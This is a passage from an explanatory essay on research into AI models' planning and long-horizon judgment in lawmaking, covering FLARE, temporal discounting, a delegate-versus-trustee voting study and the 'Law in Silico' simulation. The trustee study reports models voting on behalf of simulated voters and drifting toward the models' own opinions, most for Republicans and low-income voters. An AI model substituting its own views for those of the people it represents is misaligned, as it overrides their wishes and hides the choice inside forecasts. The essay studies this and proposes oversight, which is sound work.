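The remaining cause, planning one step at a time, is easiest to study when a model has all the information it needs. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses questions that a model answers by following links in a database of facts. For example, to find which river runs through the birthplace of a film's director, the model has to move from the film to the director, then to the town and then to the river. A link that looks promising at the start may not lead to the answer.

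One study compared three ways for the same small Llama model to choose links: taking the link that looked best at each step, keeping several promising routes open, or simulating where each link would lead before choosing. As questions required more steps, the accuracy of the first method fell quickly. Keeping several routes open helped only a little, while accuracy fell less when the model looked ahead. All three methods did about equally well when the researchers forced a correct first step and failed when they forced a tempting wrong one, so most of the lost accuracy came from the first choice.

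Their mathematical argument starts with a rule that always takes the action with the highest immediate score:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a} \hat{u}(s,a)$$

Here $s$ is the current situation, $a$ is an available action and $\hat{u}$ is the score, which need not reflect anything that happens later. Wang, Wu and colleagues prove that for any such score that rates one action above another, there are worlds where the rule earns no reward while another path earns an arbitrarily large one. They also prove that looking one step ahead is enough to find the best path in some worlds where every rule of this kind fails.

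These proofs concern worst cases and do not show that a language model has to choose by immediate scores, because a model can write "the losses begin in year four" before it answers. Looking one extra step ahead is often not enough. After two years, Policy A leads Policy B by 20 to −10, and a model has to look seven years ahead to see B overtake it.

The researchers' own system, FLARE, simulates several futures for each possible action and chooses a first step based on how they end. It takes only that step, then plans again. A small Llama model with FLARE often outperformed GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning. Both models are old now, but the comparison shows that a better procedure can compensate for a weaker model.

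A legislature would find this harder to use. The database records exactly where each link leads, but the next state of a housing market has to be forecast. Errors in these forecasts compound over seven years, as in the San Francisco example. Even so, the ranking of two policies can stay the same. If A's later losses were really 4 a year instead of 8, it would still end at 2, far behind B's 27. A model can therefore give good advice without forecasting every year accurately, but the advice should include how wrong the forecast would have to be to change it.

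Replanning also depends on being able to change course. A legislature can imitate FLARE by trying a rule in one district for two years before extending it, or by adding a sunset clause. Neither helps much if the first step allows something irreversible, such as the demolition of a block of flats.

### A longer view gives the model's opinions more room

Changing how much a model discounts the future may be simpler than improving its forecasts. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested how models choose between rewards at different times. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini, chose later rewards when the prompt encouraged them to think about the future. An official could shift such a model toward later rewards by adding a sentence or two to the prompt. This would help with Policy A only if the model's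 forecast of the later years was accurate.

*From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses an old distinction from political theory between a *delegate*, who votes as constituents want, and a *trustee*, who votes for what the representative thinks is good for them. The researchers had GPT-4o invent 100 American voters, then asked four models to vote on policies on each voter's behalf.

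As a delegate, a model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how good a "yes" and a "no" would be for the person. In one version, it gave each option a score from 0 to 100 for six five-year periods, and the researchers combined the scores:

$$U = \sum_{t=0}^{5} \alpha^t u_t$$

Here $u_t$ is the score for period $t$, and $\alpha$ sets how much later periods count. If $\alpha$ is 1, all six periods count equally, and if it is 0.5, each period counts half as much as the one before.

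The researchers also asked each model for its opinion, without describing any voter. On contested subjects such as immigration and the minimum wage, long-term voting moved the results towards the model's own opinion.

| Model | Agreement with its own opinion as delegate | As long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

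Support for increasing immigration rose from 59% to 92% on average. The invented Republicans changed most. On contested subjects, their votes matched the models' opinions 19% of the time under delegates and almost 62% under long-term trustees. Among Democrats, agreement with the models fell slightly, from 92% to 86%. Agreement rose from 54% to 76% among voters earning under $50,000, compared with a rise from 73% to 78% among those earning over $100,000.

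Suppose, for example, a model estimates that "no" is better for a voter by 10 points in the first five years and that "yes" is better by 5 points in each later period. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the later periods add up to 4.8 points and the model votes "no". With the longer view of $\alpha$ at 1, they add up to 25 and it votes "yes", because the first period now carries one-sixth of the total weight instead of about half. Data from similar places might show whether the first forecast is reasonable, but there is much less data for checking forecasts for years 10 to 30. A slight preference that the model learned in training can therefore shift the later estimates enough to decide the vote without any one of them looking absurd.

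Taking the long view also appeared to bring benefits. On subjects where experts largely agree, such as vaccination, trustees usually voted with the experts more often. Support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. But the models' own opinions already matched the experts' on all these subjects, so the experiment cannot show whether thinking about the long term led the models towards the evidence or towards what they already believed. On tariffs, GPT-4o mini's agreement with the experts fell from 64% to 3%, though Fulay and colleagues found that its answers there depended on the wording of the proposal.

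The voters were invented too, so nobody knows how well the delegates represented real people. A Republican who saw the model's reasons might agree that he had neglected his long-term interests, or might object that the model was wrong about them. A legislature could reduce the danger by publishing the model's estimates for each period and letting elected members decide how much weight each period gets. The members could then see when a recommendation depended on, say, a 5-point advantage in 2050.

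### Laws revised from lawsuits

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Law in Silico*, let a model revise laws as people reacted to them. Their simulation has one company and three workers in an isolated town. The company tries to maximise its profit, while the workers try to improve their pay, hours, safety and savings. A model acting as judge may punish only what the law already forbids, and another acting as legislator reads the lawsuits at intervals and adds, changes or removes rules. All the agents use DeepSeek-Chat. A run covers four months, and each party makes two decisions a month.

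In one setting the town starts without any laws. The workers' first lawsuits fail because there is nothing to enforce, so the workers protest and strike. In the second month the legislator begins to close gaps in the law. The company then looks for ways to exploit workers that the new rules do not cover, such as spending less on safety after the law protects wages. Higher fines have a similar effect, since they make one kind of exploitation less profitable and another relatively more attractive. The workers' welfare index averaged 67.5 in this setting and 58.8 in a town that never had laws. Each setting had only six runs and the results varied widely, so chance could account for much of the difference.

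Other runs began with a few basic laws, including a minimum wage of $30 an hour, and these also had side effects. Workers who wanted more than the minimum sometimes turned to protest, because a lawsuit could get them only what the law promised. Companies also tested whether they could pay less. One might pay $29.50 an hour and restore the legal wage only after a worker sued.

This way of making law is itself short-sighted, because the legislator forbids a harm only after it occurs. Before passing the first rule, the legislator could consider which cost the company would cut next, since there are only three options: pay, hours and safety. Wang, Chen and colleagues did not test a legislator that does this.

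A legislator that relies on lawsuits misses harms that nobody reports, as with complaints in the UAE. The table gives the average number of lawsuits per run.

| Setting | By workers | By the company |
|---|---|---|
| No initial laws, honest courts | 7.0 | 0.8 |
| No initial laws, corrupt courts | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| Workers trust the courts | 9.2 | 0 |
| Workers distrust the courts | 0 | 4.8 |
| Basic laws, no charge for suing | 5.5 | 1.8 |
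| Basic laws, costly lawsuits | 5.8 | 0 |

In the corrupt town, any ruling or new law that favoured workers had a 70% chance of being reversed. Workers sued about half as often there, while the company used the courts against them. Where workers distrusted the courts, they never sued at all. That result follows closely from their prompt, which stated that companies always win, but it means the legislator would receive several complaints about workers and none about wages, even if the company was underpaying everyone. The legislator could reasonably conclude from its records that the town needed stricter rules on strikes.

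The evidence about the cost of suing is weaker. In the runs where suing was costly, a worker had to pay $200 and miss work to sue. A full-time worker paid $29.50 an hour instead of $30 loses $20 a week, so a successful claim would have to recover ten weeks of underpayment to cover the fee. Wang, Chen and colleagues argue that such costs deterred workers, whose welfare averaged 69.6 instead of 74.7. But workers filed slightly more lawsuits when suing was costly. The lower welfare may come from the fees and missed work, or from chance, since there were again only six runs.

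A government could find some of the missing harms by checking a random sample of payslips. Unlike lawsuits, these checks do not depend on whether a worker can afford to sue or expects to win.

### What a simulated society leaves out

In *Law in Silico*, the same model, DeepSeek, plays the company, the workers, the judge and the legislator. If DeepSeek cannot come up with a particular way to evade a wage law, the company will not use it and the legislator will never have to respond. The simulation can produce consequences its designers did not expect, but it can hardly produce one that the model could not come up with. The epidemic simulation is different because its equations make a late decision harmful whether or not the model can predict their results.

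Simulated people can also respond far too neatly to a law. Wang, Chen and colleagues ran a separate test in which 10,000 simulated people could steal a luxury bag, hit someone with a bottle or sell sex. They report that the crime rates largely matched those of four real countries. But the share of people who would steal one particular bag is not the same measure as recorded thefts per person, so a match may be a coincidence. The results also varied by model. In the first country, Qwen's assault rate was close to the official figure, and Llama's was 46 times as high.

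Crime in that simulated country disappeared completely once people expected serious punishment, such as one or two years in prison for theft. Real prisons hold many people whom such penalties did not deter. A legislator who trusted the simulation might adopt longer sentences expecting theft to end, but mainly increase the prison population.

Researchers also need to compare a model's mistakes in a simulation with those people make. Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan call their mayor's behaviour human-like, but no people played the game. Researchers could give fifty city officials the same weekly figures and see whether they acted earlier than the model. The officials might do worse, especially if the prompt also told them to keep the city open by default.

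Critics have long accused real legislatures of short-sightedness too. Congress, for example, kept overriding Medicare's automatic cuts although it could see the backlog growing. A member who faces an election in three years has a reason to support Policy A even after reading a perfect forecast. Sahoo (2026) speculates in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that AI could make this worse by directing institutions towards visible crises and away from slow problems. A model has no seat to lose, so it could at least show members the losses in years four to ten before they vote. It cannot make them care about those losses, and the simulations leave out most of what would decide the outcome, including lobbying, elections and public anger.

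The simulations are still useful for finding clear failures. If a model cannot keep a pasture alive when it knows exactly how fast the grass grows, a government should not let it manage a fishery with uncertain data. Success in a simulation is weaker evidence that a model can manage a real fishery, because real fishermen may lie about their catch and the fish may move.

Researchers could make the test more relevant to lawmaking by hiding a delayed side effect in the program. In one run, for example, a rule on rents could start reducing the number of rented flats after four years, while in another it would cause no harm. The model would write the law and choose what to measure without being told whether the rule would cause harm. The researchers could then count how many rented flats were lost before the model detected the effect, and how often it reported harm when there was none.
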